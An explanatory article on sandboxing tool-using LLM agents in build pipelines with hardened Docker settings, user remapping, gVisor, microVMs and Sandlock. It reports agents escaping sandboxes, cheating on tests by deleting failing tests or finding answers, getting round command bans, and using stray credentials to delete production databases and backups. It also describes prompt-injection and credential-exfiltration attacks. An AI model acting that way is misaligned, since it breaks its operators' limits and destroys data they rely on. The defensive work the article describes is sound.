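# Docker sandboxes, read-only mounts and guardrail proxies for LLM agents that use tools

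## Why confine an AI agent that works in a build pipeline?

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Software companies now put agents into their pipelines, the automated steps that build, test and deploy software (CI/CD). An agent there can repair a broken build overnight with nobody watching, but it can also delete files, leak passwords or break a live service, either by mistake or because somebody planted an instruction where the agent would read it.

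Operators limit that damage in two main ways. They run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change and reach. Many build the sandbox with Docker, a common tool for running software in isolated containers. Operators also place guardrail proxies outside the sandbox. These programs check the agent's requests before passing them on. Both measures take work to set up and make the agent somewhat less useful, so whether they are worthwhile depends on what goes wrong without them.

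### A failing build at a ticket shop

Suppose a small company sells theatre tickets online. Every change to its code starts a pipeline job on a runner, the machine that executes the job. One evening, a new version of a date library makes a test fail, and the build stops. The pipeline starts an agent with instructions to find out why the build failed, fix it, and ask for a deployment if the tests pass.

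The program around the model sends it this instruction and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run a command or use a service. Its first call here is to read the build log. The program fetches the log, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then requests a source file, an edit and a test run. The tests fail with a new error, the program adds the error to the conversation, and the model tries a second edit. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) count this self-correction among the chief benefits of agents, because the same unaltered model gives better answers once it can compile, fail and retry without a person driving each step. When the tests pass, the model makes one last call to request a deployment. A separate job with more privileges than the agent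 has would carry it out.

Some of these tools are plain commands on the runner. The agent reaches others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for listing and calling tools that servers offer. At the ticket shop, one MCP server provides tools for the issue tracker and pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague can review), and another offers a single tool that requests a deployment.

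The repair needs the repository, the log, a source of software packages, a connection to the model's provider and two MCP servers. By default the agent may get far more. In GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code host GitHub, every part of a job runs in one trust domain unless someone configures it otherwise. *Under the hood*, GitHub's account of how it secures agents in Actions, warns that a rogue agent can therefore interfere with MCP servers, access authentication secrets and contact any host on the internet. Shared access is convenient for a script that does the same thing every night, but it is riskier for an agent, which chooses its steps as it goes, partly based on text that strangers wrote. The ticket shop's runner might well hold the deployment key and the password to the live database, neither of which the agent needs to fix a date test.

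An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has if it failed or were hijacked. *How we contain Claude across products*, published by the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, builds its account of agent security around this idea. It splits risk into the chance of a failure and the damage one could do. Better models and safeguards have reduced the chance, while the possible damage has grown with the access that companies grant. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, but it now routinely grants that access. Overall risk can therefore rise even as failures become rarer. For example, an agent that fails a tenth as often but can destroy a hundred times as much has ten times the expected loss.

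### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the threats by origin into users, the model itself and outside attackers.

Users do harm through malice or carelessness. A developer at the ticket shop might tell the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command that the developer does not understand, and the agent would do roughly what the developer asked.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones nobody thought to write down. At the ticket shop, the easiest way to get a passing build is to delete the failing test. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures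 this sort of cheating on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives figures for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Anthropic tested sandbox escapes more directly by running its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where the model could solve most scenarios only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Because Anthropic left the openings there on purpose, the figures measure how often a model takes an opening that exists, not how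 often a sound sandbox fails. Anthropic also notes that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behavior in real work harder to predict from the test.

Outside attackers can target the ordinary software around the agent. They can also use prompt injection, a newer method in which text in a file, web page, message or tool result steers the agent towards actions its operator did not intend. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for customers, gives the example of a README, the introductory file in a code repository, containing unusual instructions that the agent adds to its plan. This works because the operator's instruction, the build log and the README all reach the model as text in one conversation, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information.

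Outsiders can get text to the ticket shop's agent in several ways. Anyone can file an issue in its public tracker, and people the company has never met write the date library's release notes. GitHub's engineers describe how an agent that follows injected instructions and can run commands could search the runner for credentials, then upload them or hide them in a public issue or comment. Hiding them in a comment is hard to defend against because writing comments may be part of the agent's job. GitHub therefore designs its system assuming that the agent will try to read and write things it should not, and will also misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

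### How often injection works

The newest published attack success rates come from Gray Swan's tracker, as the press reported them in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers getting through within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. iAfrica places Anthropic's models close behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did far worse. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A firm that hosts an open-weight model for its pipeline, perhaps to keep its code in-house, faces a very different risk from one that rents Gemini.

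The phrase "within 15 attacks" matters because an attacker who fails can usually try again. In July 2026 figures from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the success rate rose to 20.0% within fifteen attempts. If the attempts had been independent, that rate would have been about 38% (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The lower figure suggests that some situations resist repeated attacks while others give way easily, so persistence helps the attacker, but less than it would if attempts were independent. The rate for Anthropic's Opus 5 was 2.0% after fifteen attempts, below Sol's rate for one. The July and December numbers may come from different attacks, so they are not good evidence of a trend.

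Against the best models, a persistent attacker succeeds in roughly one in forty of these cases. That is a real achievement for the models, but a poor sole defence for a production database. The ticket shop cannot limit how many issues strangers file, and its agent runs whenever a build breaks. Schneier on Security treats it as known that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, even as defenders get much better at blocking it in specific cases. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public competitions with cash prizes, so they are a fair sample of what skilled people try today, but attackers will adapt to future models.

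### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-known recent case of damage involved no attacker. In late April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, hit a mismatch in account credentials during a routine task in a test environment. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Gizmochina's retelling of founder Jer Crane's account, the agent searched the codebase without stopping to ask, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send the company's cloud provider a command that deleted a storage volume belonging to the production database.

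The provider, Railway, let the same call delete the backups attached to that volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of customer data from the live system. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the case as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and records direct harm to both the company and its customers.

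Most of the public information comes from Crane's own post, so claims about the agent's exact reasoning warrant some caution. The chain of access is clear enough. A task in a test environment could read a token that it did not need, and that token allowed it to destroy production storage with one request. The same request could also delete the backups. A better model might have stopped at the credential mismatch, but a sandbox without the token would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did.

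### Why not tell the agent to behave, or ask a person?

The simplest control is to instruct the agent not to touch production. This helps most of the time, but Vyskočil and colleagues report from experience that agents sometimes disobey such orders, often apologise afterwards, and then may do the same thing again. No current training method guarantees obedience. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to stop all changes to production. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When its owner, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation.

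Lists of forbidden commands fail, though they look stricter than confinement, because a computer offers many ways to get the same result. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that were barred from using a version-control command and got around the ban with a script. The list is equally weak whether the agent means well or ill. A second model could watch the first, but whatever fools the first may also fool the second.

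The remaining option is to ask a person before each risky step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began this way: it could read freely but needed permission to write files, run commands or use the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may well have been harmless. But Anthropic also saw users pay less attention as the prompts piled up, a problem it calls approval fatigue. This appeared within weeks of launch. Experienced users let the agent approve its own steps about twice as often as new users did, and relied on interrupting it when it went wrong. That requires somebody at the screen who can read the commands, but at the ticket shop the build breaks in the evening, after the developers have gone home.

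To reduce permission prompts, Anthropic ran Claude Code's commands in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Commands could read files and write inside the working folder, but had no network access by default. The agent could mostly work within those limits without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped, but it does show that confinement can give an agent more freedom to work, because a person no longer has to judge actions whose worst outcome is a damaged working folder.

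The strongest argument against relying on the model and the user comes from an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026. A researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. The team then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of them.

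This result differs from the injection rates of two or three per cent because the benchmarks mostly hide hostile text in material that the agent reads, and developers train models to distrust such text. Here the instruction came from the user, whose wishes the agent is there to carry out, so a filter had nothing unusual to detect. All 25 runs also used the same prompt, so the result mostly shows how reliably one good lure can work. Anthropic judged that the only defences that would have held were a network rule that blocks the outgoing request whatever its purpose and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach. The team later shared the working prompt on its internal chat, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat.

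### A test for a real check

Computer security has had a standard for controls of this kind since the 1970s. A reference monitor stands between a program and the resources it tries to use, and allows or denies each access. It must check every access, the program it controls must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough to verify.

"Always invoked" means that nothing can bypass the check. A list of forbidden commands fails this requirement, as the version-control example shows. A check can also fail it by running too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let material from a newly opened project take effect before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept before reading such material.

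An instruction in the prompt fails the second test because later text in the same conversation can override it. A much stronger control can fail the same test. If the ticket shop stored its agent's list of allowed hosts in the repository, the agent could rewrite the list, since its job is to edit the repository.

The third test is whether somebody can examine the whole mechanism and be confident that it does what it should. Nobody can do this for a language model, so a model is useful as an extra filter but weak as the final barrier. A short file of rules passes easily. The operating system's kernel, which enforces most sandboxes, falls in between because it is far too large for anyone to verify in full, but attackers and defenders have probed it for decades. Anthropic's record suggests that such probing matters a good deal. Across its products, the mature parts held, including the system-call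 filters and the hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines), and the flaws turned up in the newer code that the company had written around them.

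## What does a Docker container separate, and what does running as non-root add?

A Docker container is a group of ordinary Linux processes whose access is restricted by the host's kernel. The kernel limits what they can see, how much memory and processor time they can use, and which privileged operations they can perform. Docker sets these limits when the container starts, and its defaults suit a trusted program better than an agent that strangers can influence. In particular, a program that runs as root in an ordinary container is also root to the host's kernel.

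### From `docker run` to the agent's first command

Suppose the ticket shop's pipeline starts its agent with `docker run` and no options. The command sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background program that normally runs as root on the host. The daemon uses a small helper program to create a process for the container. The helper applies the restrictions one after another before it starts the agent's program.

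A container's separation from the host starts with namespaces, each of which gives the process its own view of one kind of system resource. In its process namespace, the agent's program is process number 1 and cannot see or signal the host's processes. Its mount namespace holds a separate file tree from the image, the packaged file system that Docker starts containers from. Other namespaces cover the network, the host name, and the shared memory through which processes exchange data. Infosec Institute's *How Docker primitives secure container environments* also lists a namespace for user IDs. Docker supports it but leaves it off by default, so an ordinary container shares the host's user IDs, as Datadog's *Containers should not share the host's user namespaces* notes.

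According to Docker, some resources have no namespace, including the system clock and the kernel's keyring. A container that could set the clock would change it for the host and every other container, so something other than a namespace has to block the attempt.

The helper also places the process in a control group, which the kernel uses to measure and limit the process's use of memory, processor time and disk. These limits can stop one container from starving the others of resources, but Docker's security documentation notes that control groups don't keep one container out of another's data. A plain `docker run` doesn't prevent starvation either, because Docker sets no memory or processor limit by default. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a host that runs short of memory starts killing processes, and killing the wrong one can bring down the whole system. Docker makes its own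 daemon less likely to be killed, but it doesn't protect the shop's other jobs on the same runner in this way.

Docker also limits a container's root user through Linux capabilities. Traditional Unix lets root do anything and makes everybody else pass permission checks. Linux divides root's power into separate capabilities, such as changing a file's owner or loading code into the kernel. A copy of Docker's command reference kept by the Chromium browser project lists 14 capabilities that a container's root user keeps by default and 27 that Docker withholds. Root in the container cannot set the clock, load kernel modules or reconfigure the network, but it keeps `DAC_OVERRIDE`, which lets a process ignore file permissions, and `SETUID`, which lets it switch to another user's ID.

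An operator can read these sets from the kernel. Project Atomic (2016), a Red Hat project for running containers, did this for a root process in a default container and got `a80425fb`. In binary, that number has fourteen ones, one for each capability. The bounding set, which limits what the process can gain by running other programs, had the same value. A non-root process normally starts with no active capabilities, but its bounding set still contains all fourteen unless the operator removes some.

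The last step is seccomp, which filters system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel for services. Docker's default filter is an allowlist, and any call not on it fails with a "permission denied" error. The filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. Most of the significant blocked calls also require a capability that the container lacks, so an attacker would have to get past both checks, but for a few the filter is the main obstacle. Docker blocks io_uring, a fast interface for input and output, because attackers can use flaws in it to break out of containers.

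### The host kernel checks numbers, not names

The kernel identifies users by number. Root is user 0, and a file's owner is also stored as a number. The mount namespace normally hides the host's files from the agent, so their ownership hardly matters unless a bind mount makes a host file visible in the container or a process escapes.

Suppose somebody at the ticket shop has exposed two host files to the container by mistake. The deployment key belongs to root, user 0. An access token belongs to the runner's ordinary account, user 1001. Each file's permissions let only its owner read or write it.

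If the agent runs as root in an ordinary container, it can read and change both the key and the token. It owns the key because root is user 0 in both the container and the host, and the `DAC_OVERRIDE` capability lets it bypass the permissions on the token. Dropping every capability would protect the token but not the key, since an owner needs no capability to open its own file.

The simplest remedy is to run the agent as a non-root user in the container. Docker's `--user` option sets the user ID, say 10001, and the host kernel uses the same ID. If no account on the host has that ID, the agent can open neither file. If the shop had picked 1001 instead, the agent would own the runner's token. Anthropic's sample command uses 1000, which on many Linux machines is also the ID of the first user account. That is convenient on a laptop, because the agent can edit its user's project without any change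 of ownership, but the agent also owns any of that person's other files that get into the container.

User-namespace remapping leaves the agent as root inside the container but maps its user ID to a different one on the host. In the example from Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace*, the host reserves 65,536 IDs starting at 231072, so user 0 in the container becomes 231072 on the host, user 1 becomes 231073, and so on. According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, the kernel translates IDs back to the host's values whenever a process opens a file, so being root in the container does not help the agent open the deployment key. The agent's capabilities also apply only to resources that belong to its own namespace. Even if the operator gave a remapped root user the capability to set the system clock, that user could not set it, because the clock belongs to no namespace.

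A rootless engine goes further and runs the Docker daemon as an ordinary user. With remapping alone, the daemon is still root, and a flaw in it could give an attacker the whole host. Docker's *Rootless mode* describes running without root as a defence against flaws in the daemon and in the software that starts containers. A rootless engine also maps user IDs differently. According to Docker's *UID/GID mapping*, root in the container becomes the user who runs the engine, and any other user *n* becomes the first number in the range plus *n* − 1.

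If the runner's account, 1001, runs the rootless engine and the range again starts at 231072, the possibilities are:

| Arrangement | User in container | User on host | Can open root's deployment key? | Can open the runner's token? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Ordinary container, root | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary container, non-root | 10001 | 10001 | No | No |
| Remapped container, root | 0 | 231072 | No | No |
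| Remapped container, non-root | 10001 | 241073 | No | No |
| Rootless engine, root | 0 | 1001 | No | Yes |
| Rootless engine, non-root | 10001 | 241072 | No | No |

"Rootless" therefore doesn't specify which user the agent runs as inside the container. An agent running as root under a rootless engine has the rights of the account that started the engine, which on a developer's laptop might include access to SSH keys, cloud credentials and every other project. Running the engine under a dedicated account reduces this exposure, as does running the agent as non-root inside the container.

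None of these arrangements protects a file that everyone on the host may read, or anything the operator deliberately gives the agent. The PocketOS agent could still have read the token in its codebase if it had been running as user 10001.

### A hardened command for the ticket shop

For the broken date test, the pipeline could put the repository and an empty home folder in a job directory, `/srv/jobs/4127`, and make user 10001 the owner. On an ordinary Docker engine it could then start the agent like this:

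```bash
docker run --rm \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges=true \
  --memory 3g --memory-swap 3g \
  --cpus 1.5 \
  --pids-limit 300 \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/jobs/4127,dst=/work \
  --env HOME=/work/home --workdir /work/repo \
  --network none \
  ticketshop/build-agent:7
```

With the file options, the agent can write only to its job directory and a temporary folder. `--network none` cuts it off from the network, and so from its model, until the shop adds a controlled way out through a proxy.

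`--user` sets both the user and the group to 10001. Without it, Docker uses the image's default user, which is root unless the image's builder chose another. A root process that escaped the container or reached host files through a mistaken mount would act as user 0 on the host. Docker calls running as an unprivileged user the best way to prevent privilege escalation from within a container. For programs that must run as root, it recommends remapping the container's root user to a less privileged user on the host.

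`--cap-drop ALL` is useful even for a user who starts without capabilities, because it also empties the bounding set, which limits the capabilities a process can gain. Setuid programs, such as `sudo`, run with their owner's identity instead of the caller's, and many images contain several. If the shop left the option out, a setuid program owned by root could give the agent all fourteen default capabilities. With the option, it can give none of them, because a process cannot recover capabilities that the container engine dropped before starting it, as Red Hat explains.

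`--cap-drop ALL` removes root's special privileges, but the agent could still become user 0 and so own root's files, including the exposed deployment key. `no-new-privileges` prevents this by making the kernel ignore the setuid bit on every program that the agent or its child processes start.

The command has no seccomp option because Docker applies its default filter unless an option overrides it. The common mistake is to switch the filter off with `seccomp=unconfined` after a program fails, which lets the agent make every system call its remaining privileges allow. A custom filter can be stricter than the default, and Anthropic's sample command has a place for one. But it is another file to maintain, and it won't receive updates to Docker's default filter. Docker recommends keeping the default, which seems right for a small company.

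The resource limits protect the runner from the agent's mistakes as much as from attackers. If the agent's edit creates a loop that collects dates forever, `--memory 3g` makes the kernel kill a process in the container once memory runs out, and the rest of the runner carries on. `--memory-swap 3g` limits the total of memory and disk-backed swap, so setting it equal to `--memory` leaves no swap. Without this flag, the container could use 6 GB in all on a host with swap. If the memory limit is too low, the agent sees only that its test process died and may try to fix code that was already correct.

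`--cpus 1.5` limits the container to one and a half processors' worth of time. Without it, a runaway test can slow down every other job on the machine. `--pids-limit 300` caps the number of processes, including threads. Without that cap, a script that keeps starting copies of itself would use up all the processes the host allows, and even an administrator might be unable to start the command that stops it. The shop should measure a normal build before copying any of these numbers, since a large parallel test run could easily need more than 300 threads.

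### What stops working

Vyskočil and colleagues also list the freedom to install missing packages as one of the main advantages of agents. The hardened command removes some of that freedom, because system package managers such as `apt` write to folders that belong to root and are read-only here. `sudo` doesn't help, because `no-new-privileges` disables it.

The date repair should still succeed, because most programming languages let an ordinary user install libraries in a project or home folder. If the new version needed a system library, the agent would have to stop and propose a change to the image. A separate job would have to rebuild the image each time, but the next run would start with the library in place. Smaller problems are easier to fix. For example, SSH refuses to run for a user number that has no entry in the image's list of accounts, so the shop should add one for 10001.

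Some build tools need root for tasks such as mounting file systems or setting the owners of files in a package. The hardest case is building and running containers inside the container. Docker's *Tips* shows that even a rootless Docker engine needs the `--privileged` option when it runs inside an ordinary Docker container. That option grants all capabilities and access to all the host's devices, and it turns off the seccomp filter. Giving the agent the host's Docker socket, which carries commands to the daemon, is no safer, because whoever controls that daemon effectively has root on the host.

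Remapping avoids some of this trouble because programs still run as root inside the container. A remapped agent could install system packages if the shop also relaxed the options that block them. But remapping applies to the whole daemon, and switching it on hides existing images and containers, so Docker advises starting with a fresh installation. The shared job directory would also have to change owner from user 10001 to user 241073, or the agent could not write to its own repository. An operator can exempt a single container, but its files still belong to user 231072, and `sudo` then fails because its program file must belong to user 0.

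A rootless engine can run a job without enforcing its resource limits. Docker says the engine ignores `--memory`, `--cpus` and `--pids-limit` unless the host has version 2 of control groups and systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems. Even with both, the engine can usually limit only memory and process counts, not processor time, until an administrator changes the host's settings. The ticket shop could therefore run the same command on a rootless engine and get fewer protections.

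Running as a non-root user takes the least effort of these measures, and it keeps the agent away from both files in the example. Remapping is worthwhile when an image requires root. A rootless engine makes most sense on machines where people start agents under their own accounts. Docker warns that, with an ordinary daemon, membership of the `docker` group amounts to root access on the host. The Terok environment of Vyskočil and colleagues runs every task in its own hardened container on a rootless engine (Podman, an alternative to Docker) and lets the agent work there without asking permission.

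### A kernel flaw that ignored user IDs

These protections depend on the kernel carrying out its own checks correctly. On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw called Copy Fail that affected unpatched Linux kernels going back to 2017. According to Docker (2026), any unprivileged user who could reach a certain part of the kernel could temporarily change what every process on the host saw in any readable file. A default container gave enough access. The attacker needed neither root nor any added capability, so running the agent as user 10001 would not have prevented the attack. The changes could also affect the host and other containers that used the same files.

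The hardened command would have helped a little, because `no-new-privileges` blocks the most direct way of turning the flaw into root access inside the container. Other processes could still read the altered files.

An exploit was public before many Linux distributions had a fix, so Docker tried to block access to the vulnerable part of the kernel. Its first attempt, in version 29.4.2, used the seccomp filter. Seccomp can check a system call's number and simple arguments, but not data that an argument points to. One older system call passes its arguments through such a pointer, so Docker had to block it completely, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 restored the call and put the block in AppArmor and SELinux, two kernel security systems that check the operation itself, whichever call led to it.

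Each setting had a weakness. The seccomp rule missed one route, and the newer rules work only on hosts with AppArmor or SELinux switched on. Docker lists AppArmor as unsupported in rootless mode, so operators who chose a rootless engine for safety could have missed that protection. Operators who had written their own seccomp filter would not have received the new seccomp rule through the update. The real fix was a patched kernel, which Ubuntu did not yet have when Docker published its account on 27 May.

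Running as non-root is still useful because mistaken mounts and careless commands are common, and user IDs stop many of them. But Copy Fail shows that it offers weak protection against someone who can attack the kernel that all the containers share.

### Giving the agent sudo inside a virtual machine

Docker takes the opposite approach in Docker Sandboxes, its product for coding agents. Each agent gets a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and can use `sudo` there. It can install system packages, change the network settings and run containers on a separate Docker engine inside the machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the design relies on the hypervisor as the boundary rather than on the separation between users inside the virtual machine. If the agent becomes root, it controls a kernel that serves only that agent.

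*Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* gives provisional advice from University of Cambridge DevOps staff who are trying this design. They consider the microVM a materially stronger boundary than a container, because the kind of kernel flaw that lets attackers escape a container does not by itself break a microVM. They also warn that it does not replace a review of the agent's code, and that an agent can still misuse any outside service it is allowed to contact.

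For a task like the date repair, which needs no system packages, a non-root container is the simpler choice. It is sound as long as the operator keeps the kernel patched and accepts the risk of a flaw that has no fix yet. An agent that has to build containers or install whatever an unfamiliar project requires is better off with `sudo` in a virtual machine than with a growing list of exceptions to the hardened command. Giving an agent `sudo` in an ordinary container without remapping makes little sense, because a single command then makes it user 0 on the host's kernel.

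Giving an agent `sudo` in a virtual machine is safe only if everything worth protecting is outside the machine. A root user inside can read every secret stored there and change every file that the host shares with write access. Root can also switch off any firewall or logging program running in the machine, which breaks the old requirement that a program must not be able to alter the controls on it. If the ticket shop had to keep such a control inside the virtual machine, it should run the agent as non-root there too, without `sudo`.

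## When does an agent need its own kernel?

Docker's default filter still lets programs in a container make more than 250 kinds of system call to the kernel they share with the host, and each one runs code with full control of the machine. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha (2026) warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to escape the container. Copy Fail showed that an attacker may need little initial access.

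Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports tests in which leading AI models escaped from misconfigured containers. Correct settings prevent those escapes, but an unpatched kernel flaw is dangerous even when every setting is right. Until a patch arrives, the best protection is to keep the agent from using the host's kernel directly. gVisor gives the agent a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and a microVM gives it a second real kernel.

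### gVisor: a kernel that runs as a program

Suppose the ticket shop's test run opens a file of date formats. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel finds the file, checks the permissions and returns the contents. Under gVisor, a program called the Sentry intercepts the request. The Sentry reimplements much of Linux and keeps its own records of processes, memory and open files, so it can handle many calls itself. When it needs a file from the host, a helper called the Gofer passes the request to the host.

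The Sentry still relies on the host's kernel for some work, but it makes far fewer kinds of system call than the agent's programs could, so the agent usually can't reach a flaw in an obscure part of that kernel. An attacker would first have to take over the Sentry, then find a flaw in the few calls it may make. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates this isolation below that of a virtual machine because the host still handles some system calls.

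Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its chat service, claude.ai. The main danger there is that one customer's code might reach another customer or Anthropic's own systems. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents in healthcare. In both cases, the operator can keep using containers and change only the software that runs them.

### MicroVMs: a small machine for each agent

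In a microVM, the agent's programs send their system calls to a Linux kernel that serves only them. The processor's virtualisation features confine this guest kernel to the memory the host has assigned to it. When the test opens its file, the guest kernel handles the system call. The host is involved only when the guest reads from a disk or sends data over the network, which it does through devices emulated by the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host.

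To get from the guest to the host, an attacker needs another flaw, either in the monitor or in the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) calls this an architectural argument and adds that security also depends on how well the particular product is built.

Monitors differ in how much they emulate. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run customers' code in its Lambda and Fargate services, emulates six devices, according to the coding-tool company Augment Code. QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, emulates many more. Each emulated device is code that handles input from the guest, so emulating fewer devices leaves less code for an attacker to exploit. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design that gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine, also cites Firecracker's direct channel between host and guest as an advantage, because it lets the host control exactly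 which connections the guest gets.

Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine, and the operator keeps using the same images and Kubernetes commands. Docker Sandboxes is a ready-made product for coding agents. It uses Docker's own virtual machine monitor, so, as Docker points out, Firecracker's published speed and memory figures do not apply to it.

Virtual machines have also failed in tests. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a finding by the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) recommends virtualisation software with a minimal attack surface and fast patching. For the ticket shop, that favours a stripped-down microVM over a desktop virtual machine with a screen, sound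 and shared folders. The shop also has to patch the virtual machine monitor as promptly as the kernel.

### Sandlock: restricting each command

An agent can run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a container for each one causes a noticeable delay. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a lighter sandbox for such commands. It uses restrictions that any Linux user can apply to their own programs, so it needs no root access, container image or virtual machine.

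When the ticket shop's agent runs its tests, Sandlock creates a new process and restricts it before starting the test program. The process first gives up access through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict itself. It might still be able to read the system's libraries and write to the repository, but lose access to everything else in the user's home folder. A seccomp filter then blocks some system calls and sends others to a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The tests start only once the supervisor is ready.

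Sandlock's supervisor handles decisions that depend on values nobody knows in advance, such as the address a program wants to contact. A program could supply a permitted address and then replace it after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel reads it. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. It refuses any request it can't check safely.

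The rules can also become stricter during a run. Installing the date library requires the network, but testing it may not. The program that runs the agent can cut off network access when the tests start. A container with one fixed set of permissions would have to keep the network open for both steps.

Wang and Zheng tried ten simple cases, such as reading a forbidden file or contacting a host that was not on the list, and Sandlock allowed or blocked each one correctly. Those checks show that the rules work as written, but they don't test whether the rules withstand a skilled attacker. Sandlock's design also assumes the host's kernel is secure, so it isn't meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws like Copy Fail. It limits memory by counting what programs request, and a hostile program may find ways to use memory that the supervisor doesn't count. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for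 running code from mutually hostile customers on one machine.

Sandlock's methods are still useful inside a virtual machine, where they can protect one part of the guest from another. *Airlock* (2026), for example, runs the agent in a Docker container inside a virtual machine, as an unprivileged user without capabilities, and restricts its file access with Landlock. The supervisor that sends the file policy runs in a separate virtual machine.

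### What the isolation costs

The available measurements come from different machines and workloads, so they don't support a ranking.

| Isolation | Cost | Workload or conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms to start and finish, 5 ms of it overhead | Printing one line on a six-core workstation | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker container | About 260 ms to start and finish | The same | Wang and Zheng |
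| Firecracker | At most 125 ms to boot | Specification, with the serial console off | Augment Code |
| Firecracker | At most 5 MB of extra memory per machine | Specification | Augment Code |
| gVisor | 2–5 ms per new network connection | Healthcare agents calling a model | *Caging the Agents* |
| gVisor | 20–40% on file access | Reading files sequentially | *Caging the Agents* |
| Sandlock | 35 microseconds per exchange | Sending 256 bytes and back, with the supervisor checking each message | Wang and Zheng |

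A few extra milliseconds of network time hardly matter to an agent. In the healthcare deployment, each call to the model took between half a second and three seconds. Slower file access didn't matter there either, because the agents spent their time waiting for the model. But a build reads thousands of source files and packages, so the ticket shop might well notice a 20–40% slowdown in file access. Wang and Zheng also warn that gVisor can cause compatibility problems for build tools that depend on the finer details of system calls. The shop should run its full test suite under gVisor before committing to it.

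Start-up time matters more when the operator isolates each command than when it isolates the whole job. If an agent runs forty commands in a minute and each gets a fresh Docker container, the containers add about ten seconds of waiting, compared with about a quarter of a second for Sandlock. The ticket shop starts one container for the whole job, so it waits the 260 ms only once. Loading software may also take longer than booting a kernel. *Readie* (2026), a study of sandboxes for agents, reports that loading the required packages from disk in a fresh sandbox took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds.

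Sandlock added no measurable overhead to steady work. The Redis database handled about 75,000 requests a second under Sandlock, the same as without a sandbox, and 76% of that rate in Docker. Docker was as fast as no sandbox in the small network test, so its slowdown on Redis seems to come from the Redis test's set-up rather than from containers in general.

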